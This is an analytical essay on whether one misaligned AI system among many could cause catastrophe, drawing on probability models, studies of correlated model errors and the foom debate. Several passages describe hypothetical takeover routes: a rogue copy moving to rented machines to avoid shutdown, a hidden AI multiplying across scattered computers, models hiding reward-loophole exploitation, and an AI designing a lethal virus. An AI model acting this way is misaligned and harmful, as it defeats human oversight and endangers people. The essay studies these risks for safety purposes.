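# Whether one misaligned AI system among many is enough for catastrophe

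## What the question asks, and what counts as one system

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Its early literature dealt mostly with what would happen if a single, very powerful system had the wrong aims. Since then, several companies have built powerful AI models, and they run them side by side in great numbers. The question now is whether one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe when most of the others behave as intended.

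Much policy depends on the answer. If one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer in the world, and making nine systems out of ten safe achieves little. If one is not enough, safety depends on the balance between the systems that work for people and those that do not, and the world could live with some failures, as countries live with some crime.

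### The argument and its disputed step

The argument that one is enough has three steps:

1. Many AI systems will exist, from many developers and in many copies.
2. At least one of them will be both misaligned and highly capable.
3. One such system suffices to cause a catastrophe.

Step 1 is already true. Step 2 relies on small chances of failure adding up as the number of systems grows. How fast they add up depends on whether the failures are independent. Step 3 is the disputed one, and what the dispute is about depends on what the words mean.

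A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment is a disposition, so a misaligned system may do its work properly for a long time if misbehaving would not serve its aims. Once it acts on those aims outside human control, it is a rogue system. Misalignment also comes in degrees, so the two-way sorting in step 2 is a simplification. A catastrophe is the death of a large share of humanity, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. A cyberattack that shut a country's banks for a month would not qualify. The system need not survive or rule afterwards, so a rogue system that destroyed both civilisation and itself would still have caused a catastrophe.

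"Capable" is the hardest term to define. A system that could overcome every army and government on Earth if none of them had help from AI might fail in a world where other AI systems guard computer networks, watch for intruders and advise generals. In the strict sense, a system is capable enough only if it can cause a catastrophe against the opposition it would actually meet. That opposition would include defending systems, meaning AI systems that people use to detect, block or shut down a rogue one.

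If step 2 uses the strict sense, step 3 is nearly true by definition, and whoever claims that such a system will exist has to show it. If step 2 uses the looser sense, in which the system only has to be able to beat unaided humans, it is easier to grant, but step 3 becomes a large claim about how a contest between AI systems would go. The argument fails if it uses the loose sense in step 2 and the strict one in step 3. Even in the strict sense, a system that could cause a catastrophe might not do so, because it might do better by waiting or bargaining, or might expect punishment if it failed.

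A small model in the essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* makes the strict sense exact. Take n AIs with capabilities x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let AI number i go out of control. The others can shut it down if

C(the capabilities of all the others) > xᵢ

where C is a function that turns the others' separate capabilities into one number, their joint power to stop the rogue. Catastrophe, in this model, is the case where they cannot. Everything turns on the choice of C. The essay begins with the simplest choice, in which C is the capability of the single strongest opponent; an AI then escapes shutdown only if it is the most capable of all. A more hopeful choice lets the others pool their strength, so that C is the sum. With three AIs at 10, 9 and 8, the first escapes under the strongest-opponent rule, since 10 exceeds 9. Under the pooling rule it fails, since 9 and 8 make 17. A gloomier reader can change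 the numbers in the other direction. If the AI at 9 stands aside, only 8 remains to face 10, and if it joins the rogue, 8 faces 19.

A unit of capability may also count for more on one side than on the other. The offence-defence ratio is the amount of resources a defender must spend to cancel one unit that an attacker spends. At a ratio of 1, the defenders' 17 units in the example are more than enough to contain a rogue system with 10. At a ratio of 2, they would need 20, so the rogue system gets through even though the defenders have more resources.

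### One copy, one model or several models

The phrase "one misaligned system" covers at least three situations, and they differ in who is left to resist.

A model is one set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A copy is one running process of a model, and a company can start thousands of copies from the same file of weights. A run is one episode of a copy working on one task. "System" is a looser word for whatever acts as a unit in a given argument, which may be one copy or a model with all its copies.

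One AI system may have the resources of a large organisation, so comparing it to one bad person among many good ones can mislead. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a human brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips of the sort companies use to train language models draws on the order of a million watts. He adds that a single rogue AI with that much power behind it could do a lot of damage.

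The smallest case is one copy going wrong. For example, a copy that manages servers for a shipping firm might, midway through a long run, take a garbled instruction to mean that it must never stop working, and move itself to rented machines where the firm cannot switch it off. Thousands of other copies of the same model would keep working normally, and the developer, who knows the model well, could set some of them to find the stray copy. That copy would start with only one process's worth of computing power, and would need to gain money, machines or further copies of itself before it threatened anyone outside the firm. If it could reach the file of weights, however, it could multiply, and many copies would then share a fault that began in one run.

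A fault in one model can also affect all its copies. Suppose a developer trains a model with a faulty reward (the score that training pushes a model to raise), and the fault gives the model a lasting aim of gaining control over computers. Every copy then has that aim, including those that write the developer's code and those that screen its network for intruders. Resistance has to come from people and other models, and some of the copies already work inside the systems they would attack. Because the copies share weights, they would have the same aim without persuading each other, but they might not act together, since each sees only its own task and may have no safe way to signal to the rest.

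In the third case, several models become misaligned in the same way. Suppose three rival developers buy practice tasks from one supplier, and the program that grades the tasks has a loophole. All three models learn to exploit the loophole and hide that they did, and they continue this behavior in their work. Researchers call this correlated misalignment, meaning that several systems are misaligned because they share weights, data or training methods. It is distinct from collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people they work for, because models with the same flaw might never cooperate and models with different flaws might. Three misaligned models are not strictly one system, but the case is relevant here because anyone who relies on the other systems for protection is assuming that whatever misaligned the first did not also misalign them.

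In the formal model with the function C, moving from one rogue copy to one rogue AI model to several raises the rogue side's capability, if the faulty copies act together, and leaves fewer opponents. Someone who says that one system could never prevail may mean a single copy, while the person they are arguing with means a model with a hundred thousand copies.

### From one runaway system to many rivals

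For a long time the main dispute was whether a single system would leave all the others behind. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, published as a book in 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a burst in which an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that such a burst would be fast and local. According to a summary of his position reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

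Hanson's doubts came from economic history. He took the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built pioneering computer tools, including the mouse and hypertext, to help it build better tools. Despite a long head start on an enormously important technology, the team came nowhere near displacing anyone. Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Information leaks narrow it because rivals copy the leader, while prior wins widen it if they make the next win easier. Another condition on the list fits the present situation rather well. When there are more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added several of his own, including how differently the competitors are designed and how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to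 its further improvement. He thought that these two, together with self-improvement that builds on earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

The outcome that Yudkowsky feared is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. If one system holds such an advantage, the conduct of the others hardly matters, so the question of whether one misaligned system among many is enough does not arise. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the idea in Katja Grace's online reading group, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little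 reason to treat AI as exceptional. He reckoned that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold.

The idea that other AI systems would keep a bad one in check is older than Bostrom's book. A commenter in the same reading group transcribed an answer that the researcher Stephen Omohundro gave at Stanford in October 2007. Omohundro said that humans would probably be unable to monitor AIs, which think faster, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined a constitution that both humans and AIs would follow, in which each party had an interest in stopping anyone who broke the law. He also said that the thinking on this had only just begun. For years it got less attention than the runaway case.

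This has since become hard to ignore, because the top models now overtake one another often. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024 the top place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which scores models on its own index, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, with Meta's best model at 48. Two months later PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's next model had passed Google's on that index. According to the newsletter review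 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the Anthropic model leads only at its maximum setting, and one setting lower the top models tie at 62.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. These lags are measures of a lead, which is how far one system is ahead of the next best, in ability or in months.

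The indices compare only models that companies have released, not those they run internally. Models that tie on tests of reasoning and coding may not be equally matched in a struggle for control of computer networks. Seven weeks is short if AI systems take years to improve themselves, but long if they take days. And if Hanson was right about crowded fields, close competition at the top comes with a wide gap between the leaders and the ordinary system, so a hospital or a water company might have to defend itself against a rogue system using systems well behind the frontier. Still, no developer appears to be pulling away from the others in these figures, and as long as that holds, anyone who worries about a misaligned system has to ask what the other systems would do.

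Writers have responded to that question in four ways. Some hold that one misaligned system is enough, because it needs to succeed only once, while its opponents must stop every attempt. Others expect the remaining systems to stop it, through greater resources or through policing, deterrence and law. A third group fears that the remaining systems would side with the misaligned one, or at least not with humans. A fourth group rejects the question itself, because a system may behave well in one setting and badly in another, which would make it impossible to count the misaligned systems.

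## How the chance of at least one misaligned system grows with their number

A small risk becomes a large one when enough systems run it. In this section a system is a model with all its copies. Let p be the chance that any one system is misaligned, and n the number of systems. Each is aligned with probability 1 − p. If the systems are independent, the chance that all of them are aligned is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is what remains:

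1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Independence means that learning whether one system is misaligned would not change the estimate for the others. If an auditor proved that one developer's model was misaligned, the chance of misalignment in each of the others would still be p.

If each of ten systems independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one misaligned system is about 40%. The 5% is only for illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. With twenty systems, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%. The chance that a majority of the ten are misaligned, meaning six or more, is far lower, at about 3 in a million.

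Developers differ in how careful they are, and the formula can allow for that by multiplying together the systems' individual chances of being aligned. Suppose nine developers each have a 2% chance of building a misaligned system and the tenth has a 32% chance, so that the average is still 5%. The chance of at least one misaligned system is then 43%. If the tenth developer became as careful as the rest, that chance would fall to 18%.

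Here p has to be the chance that a model is misaligned and that its developer releases it anyway, perhaps because the tests missed the problem. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that systems which visibly misbehave are not much use, so developers have good reason not to release them. He worries more about systems that behave well whenever it serves them, because those look attractive to deploy. If rival developers run similar tests, a flaw that gets past one of them may get past the others too, and then the draws are not independent.

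### Correlation lowers one risk and raises the other

Suppose that all ten developers use the same training method, which has a 95% chance of working for everyone and a 5% chance of failing for everyone. The chance of at least one misaligned system is then 5%, and so is the chance of a misaligned majority, because either all ten systems are misaligned or none are. The average number of misaligned systems is still one half, as it was under independence.

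If one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the risk is therefore higher when misalignment is independent across systems (40%) than when it is correlated (5%). If catastrophe takes a majority, correlation is worse, at 5% against 3 in a million. So someone who thinks one is enough has a reason to want every developer to adopt the single best-tested method, while someone who counts on the majority to contain the rest has a reason to want the methods to differ.

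Real systems presumably lie in between. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects all ten systems, and each system otherwise has about a 4% chance of going wrong by itself, which keeps its total risk at 5%.

| | At least one of ten misaligned | Six or more misaligned | If a given system is misaligned, chance that the other nine are too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 3 in a million | 2 in a trillion |
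| 1% chance of a flaw common to all | 34% | 1% | 20% |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The shared flaw barely changes the chance of at least one misaligned system, but it makes a misaligned majority more than 3,000 times as likely. Someone who discovers that one model is misaligned and turns to the other nine for help would find no aligned system left in one case out of five (last column). Nearly all the defenders are aligned on an average day, but they are more likely to be misaligned when another system is, which is when people need them.

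Not knowing how hard alignment is has a similar effect, because if it turns out to be harder than expected, it will probably be harder for everyone. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* spreads p over a range with an average of 5%, since the true value might be much higher. Applied to the ten systems here, that spread gives a 34% chance of at least one misaligned system. The chance that a majority are misaligned is about 440 in a million, which is 160 times what it would be if p were known to be 5%.

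One reason several developers' systems might share flaws is that the developers rely on the same techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from safeguards within one system. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices needed for a safe system. They concluded tentatively, from theoretical analysis rather than experiment, that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions. By the same reasoning, if several developers all depend on techniques that a sudden jump in capability would defeat, one such jump could misalign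 several companies' models.

Independence can also help. If each system had a 95% chance of being misaligned, ten independent systems would give a 40% chance that at least one was aligned. The post *sufficiently many godzillas as an alignment strategy* proposes creating many different AIs at once for this reason. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) derives a related result from a mathematical model, that if every developer aims at human values and misses by an independent random error, the average of many models is well aligned. The independence assumption used to argue that some system will surely go wrong also makes these good outcomes more likely.

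### The system must also be capable enough

Suppose only two of the ten systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of those two is misaligned is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, compared with 40% for all ten. Correlation matters less with two systems, because it can lower the chance only from about 10% to 5%.

That calculation gives the two strongest systems the same 5% risk as the rest, which may be too low. *“Redundant” AI alignment* suggests that more advanced AIs have more complicated motivations and are harder to align, though it describes this as something of a wild guess. If the risk were 15% for each of the two, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 28%. If "capable enough" means a fixed ability, such as designing a pandemic virus, the weaker systems will reach it later, and the chance will rise back towards 40%. If the defenders improve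 as fast as the attackers, the number of systems that could beat them may stay small.

### What counts as a separate draw

A thousand copies of one model hardly provide a thousand independent chances of misalignment, because they share the same weights. Only faults that develop during a run arise separately in each copy, and counting each run as a separate system would change what it means to call a system misaligned.

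Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. At that level, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

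Models from different developers differ more, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. Good models agree on right answers simply because the answers are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

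Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

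Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and rises towards 1 as their mistakes coincide. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, so that similarities among one company's models could not drive the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, which is a problem for using one model to check another. In a separate experiment, nine models acted as judges, and all of them gave higher scores to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

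If that pattern extends to alignment, the two most capable of the ten systems are also the pair most likely to share a flaw. If the most capable one went rogue, the second most capable would be the system people most wanted to defend them, but also the one most likely to have the same flaw.

Researchers disagree about how much of this likeness is real. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they added the difficulty of each question to the baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they found a problem with this correction, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' answers, and a weakness that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated,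 and the correlation emerged only as they added models from other developers. They say that their data cannot settle which explanation is right, and that any claim of independence depends on the baseline the analyst chooses.

The dispute makes little difference to how many defenders would be left. If every developer fails at alignment, no aligned system remains, whether the developers copied each other's mistakes or the problem was too hard for all of them. The cause does matter for the remedy, because more varied training data would help against copied mistakes but might do nothing about a problem that is hard for everybody.

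A later study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), corrected for part of the effect that Jo and colleagues describe. It tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. Its baseline accounts for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, but not for questions that are simply hard. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and checking how much the two sets of text had in common. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which is about half as much but still above chance. The association was modest, but it pointed the same way on all ten benchmarks.

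The pattern also appears outside quizzes. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents running on 23 models, and again found that many of the programs failed together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models were given 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. Models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on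 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the events surprised everyone, which alone would raise the correlation.

### Shared errors are not shared aims

All of these studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, which is different from whether they have the same aims. Two models might miss the same chemistry question and have quite different aims, in which case shared errors would overstate the danger of shared misalignment. Shared errors might also understate it, because two models with perfect scores could have the same hidden aim. No one has a method for turning these correlations into a number of separate draws for misalignment. If ten models were equivalent to five separate draws, the 40% in the example would fall to 23%.

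Some evidence bears more directly on aims. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated the preferences of many models and found that they grow more alike as the models get larger, across different model families. The researchers suspect that shared training data is the cause. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for their behaviour. Cases in which all five often broke the rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed most about what to do. The researchers traced many of these cases to contradictions in the rules, so a flaw in one document had affected five models.

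Behaviour still varies considerably between models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios designed to put their good conduct under pressure, and their average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5. A spread that wide is hard to reconcile with perfect correlation, at least for conduct that a test can observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but adds that there is still little evidence of this from deployed systems.

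## The case that one misaligned system is enough

Suppose at least one misaligned system appears, while most of the others work as intended. People who think one is enough for catastrophe imagine different scenarios. The misaligned system might be so far ahead that nothing can resist it. It might be no stronger than its rivals but carry out a single attack that they cannot undo. Or it might start as one stray copy, hide, and multiply until it can take on everyone else. Each scenario needs its own assumption, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. In this section, a system is whatever pursues one set of aims, whether a single copy or a model with all its copies.

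### A lead that makes the others irrelevant

Since his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky has continued to think that one AI may well pull away from the rest. He and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a single AI could plausibly, thanks to some breakthrough, use its first-mover advantage to dominate its potential competitors and control the whole world. Even perfect alignment work by the other developers would then make no difference.

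They expect this because similar systems can have very different effects. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* (Sable is the AI in the book's fictional scenario), they compare two nuclear chain reactions that each start with 1,000 neutrons. In one, each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average, and in the other 1.02. After a hundred generations, the first has about 130 neutrons left and the second has more than 7,000. Chimpanzee and human brains are also much alike, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a similar boundary lies between today's AIs and AIs that can develop technologies of their own. If so, two models could score almost the same on every public test shortly before one of them crossed it.

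Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that ChatGPT and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were each more or less alone in their class when they came out. These examples show that one developer can reach a new capability first. They are weaker evidence that it can then keep others out, since rivals caught up with ChatGPT, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. But a misaligned system might try to hold its competitors back, which neither program tried to do.

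A misaligned AI that took the lead might not need to be far ahead. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a leading AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage by crippling rivals that are only slightly behind it. It would have to do this before they caught up, and if the lead keeps changing hands at the recent pace, it would have about seven weeks.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "hard call" whether one AI will dominate. Their broader argument does not depend on the answer, because they expect present methods to give every advanced AI aims that nobody wanted. Making a thousand of them would not help, they write in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*. This prediction that no AI would be aligned leaves open what would happen if most were. They discuss a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs only briefly, saying that if developers could make one AI in ten good, people might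 get a tenth of the universe, provided that the good AIs struck a deal on their behalf. Even a small minority of aligned systems might therefore save something if no AI dominated. So in their work, the claim that one misaligned system would defeat many aligned ones depends on a dominant first mover.

### One attack that nobody can undo

A system can cause a catastrophe without being the strongest. The model with the function C assumes that the other systems act in time. If a system released a lethal virus that spread quickly, the virus would keep spreading even if the others found and shut down every copy of that system the next day.

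Such a system need not hate anyone or want power. Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm. Because humans are the main obstacle to the goal, the AI designs a virus that decimates the population. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that widely available AI hackers and virologists would also make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

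How much it helps an attacker to need only one success depends on how many attempts it gets. If defenders stop each attempt 99% of the time, at least one of a hundred attempts will get through 63% of the time. But an attacker may not get a hundred attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads defenders to find the attacker and shut it down for good. The chance that it ever succeeds is

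s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If s is 1% and d is 50%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 2%. If failures rarely give the attacker away, so that d is only 5%, the chance rises to 17%. The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once is therefore strong when failures are hard to trace and do little to set the attacker back, but much weaker when each failure is likely to expose the attacker. The number of attackers also matters, because small chances add up across separate systems.

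Better alignment research might not keep the number of misaligned systems low. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI (AI smarter than humans across the board), it is unclear how they would stop others from building an unsafe one. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could learn as well as a human does. Computers also have advantages over brains, such as speed and memory, which would take such a machine past human intelligence. Anyone who knew the principles could then build one whose aims left out human well-being. Bengio says this shows only that someone could build a rogue AI, and he then gives reasons to expect that someone would.

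The simplest reason someone might build a rogue AI is to kill a great many people. At present few people want to do this, and they generally lack the means, but a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise to build and destroy one city or region per bomb. Other builders would mean no harm. Armies preparing for cyberwar and companies competing for customers may find that they get stronger systems by giving them more autonomy, and a careful developer cannot force the others to be careful.

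The risk from deliberate builders depends mostly on how many people have the means. If one person in 100,000 would build such a system given the means, the chance that at least one person does so is about 0.5% when 500 people have the means and 39% when 50,000 do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bengio worries about cheaper hardware and open-source models. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best models, so if companies kept releasing weights, dangerous abilities could become available to anyone soon after they first appeared. Defenders would have those months to prepare, with the help of better systems.

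A system that kills people because its owner told it to is arguably not misaligned, since it does what its user wants. The harm is the same either way, but the distinction matters for prevention, because training AI to obey its users would not prevent such killings. Bengio's proposals are therefore mostly political. He would start by banning powerful AI systems that act autonomously, and he hopes rival states would sign a treaty because a rogue AI would endanger them all. If one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, prevention has to reach everybody, and Bengio notes that some people have considered a world dictatorship that constantly watches every citizen. He opposes it and doubts it would work, because such a government would probably concentrate on keeping its own power.

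### A small system that hides and grows

In his 2026 essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who founded a nonprofit on the risks of AI, says that people who worry about rogue AI now mostly talk about coordinated failures, in which all the copies of a model turn on humans at once after plotting in secret for a long time. He thinks this could happen, but he considers it "basically guaranteed" that, unless people change course, somebody's individual copy of a superintelligent AI will go rogue because its user told it to, because it misread a command, or because it suddenly snapped. He says that today's AI agents already go rogue, but that people can still unplug them.

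Krueger describes a scenario exercise he joined in Washington about a year earlier. It started from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI that helps to improve itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. During the game an AI went rogue so openly that everyone noticed, and the players shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end the players largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the hidden AI to outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they would never think of.

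The defeat was therefore a forecast that the players made after the game ended. Its value as evidence depends on how such games work. Steven Adler, who played the AI in another *AI 2027* simulation, describes the rules in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and each 30-minute round stands for a few months. Dice decide the AI's values, and Adler's roll gave him an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. If Krueger's session followed the same rules, it could not show how capable AI will become or how often it will be misaligned, because the rules and the dice determined both. It also could not show what a superintelligence would do. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, so a human player may make the AI look too weak. The other players may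 also credit it with powers that no system would have.

An exercise can show where a plan is likely to fail. Unplugging everything would have to be organised in every country at once. The delay in the exercise was a few months, which is a long time for a system that needs only a few machines to survive, though real governments might be faster or slower.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a related exercise that RAND ran four times, with 50 players in all taking the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. Many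 players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The scenario's writers had decided the extent of that spread beforehand, so repeating the game with new players could not test whether the agents could spread that far.

More usefully, the exercise showed how much depended on identifying the attacker. Players who suspected China wanted a forceful response to deter it from moving on Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks. Players thought no government could do both. A hidden system would gain time while governments were unsure. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure, which would show more about what containment depends on. Exercises like these mostly serve to prepare officials. In *Insights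 from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe this as the purpose of three exercises they ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

Krueger points out that his example is limited mainly because the players, by unplugging the servers, also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Their game therefore tested one misaligned system against humans alone, rather than one among many aligned systems. Unplugging the servers was still reasonable, because when one model goes rogue, the others are more likely to share its flaw. Leaving them running might have let them help the rogue system, but switching them off removed the best defense against it.

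Whether a hidden system grows depends on R, the average number of new copies that each copy sets up before defenders find and delete it. If R is 1.1, ten copies become more than a thousand after fifty rounds of copying, and if it is 0.9, they die out. A copy that does nothing can stay hidden for a long time, but it has to act to make more copies, perhaps by renting computers or breaking into them, and each act gives defenders a chance to notice it. Krueger suggests that a system facing only humans could bide its time, turn people against each other, or set up a secret base and develop better technology there. It might also win over other AI systems. R would presumably be lower if the defenders had AI of their own, but nobody knows by how much.

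### The comparison with criminals and hostile states

Every society contains people who would do terrible damage if they could, and many states have hostile neighbours. Most societies survive because hostile people are few and others stop them. One misaligned system among many aligned ones looks like one criminal in a law-abiding city. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, says a single AI agent could gain control of the world only if it were better than the vast majority of other agents, both human and AI. The commenter considers this extremely unlikely because specialisation brings such large gains.

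The reply is that no criminal or hostile state could copy itself or outthink all of its opponents. Bengio writes that an AI on one computer could copy itself to any number of others it can reach and combine what all the copies learn. If one copy found a flaw in widely used software, every copy could soon be exploiting it. A system that copies itself also gets accomplices with its own aims, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit strangers who might go to the police. The copies may still find it hard to coordinate.

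This is a good answer to the comparison with human criminals, but it does not show that a rogue system would beat other AI systems, which can also copy themselves and pool what they learn. A developer can openly run a hundred thousand copies of a defending system in its own data centres, while an escaped system has to steal or rent every machine it uses. To have the same advantage over the defending systems as it has over humans, the rogue system would have to be more capable than they are, or harm would have to be easier to do than to prevent.

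Krueger adds that the defenders must also be free to use their abilities. If people insist on AIs that carry out simple, predictable instructions such as "shoot that robot", they may lose to a system that plans and acts at superhuman speed. They might do better by delegating the whole war effort to AIs, but that would hand over a great deal of power. He asks whether they would also have to keep building and empowering stronger AIs indefinitely, in case a rogue one was still hiding somewhere. This report counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, so a rogue system could lose and still cause one if people gave the defending AIs powers they could never take back.

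He also complains that many people treat it as a good result when AIs lie, cheat or steal only about 1% of the time. This seems to assume that the world can absorb a few rogue AIs, and he has never seen a satisfactory argument for that. He is right to ask for an argument, but the lack of one does not show that the assumption is false. His conclusion is more cautious than his title might suggest. He says that the answer depends critically on what the rogue system is up against, and that the outcome is less clear when other AIs are running.

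### What each route assumes

A first mover can dominate only if capability rises so sharply near the frontier that a system with a short lead can disable its rivals before they catch up. The single attack has to be one from which humanity could not recover, and a system has to be able to prepare and launch it before defenders stop it. The hidden copy has to spread to new machines faster than defenders, using their own AI systems, can find and clear them. The same evidence can count against one of these assumptions and in favour of another. For example, if developers stay within weeks of each other, no system is likely to dominate the rest, but more people will have access to a system that could carry out the single attack.

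## The case that aligned systems with more resources would win

A rogue system would probably start with a small share of resources. Even if it were a developer's whole model rather than one stray copy, people working with aligned systems would hold most of the world's computers, money, factories and laboratories. One argument concludes that these people would keep most of their influence even if nobody found the rogue system or shut it down. It assumes only that they could get as much out of each unit of resources as the rogue system does. In this section, a "system" means whatever directs a stock of resources towards one set of aims, whether that is one copy or all copies of a model.

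### Ninety-nine groups against one

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which unaligned AI (the same thing as misaligned AI) controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Divide the humans' 99% into 99 groups, so that each has as many resources as the unaligned AI.
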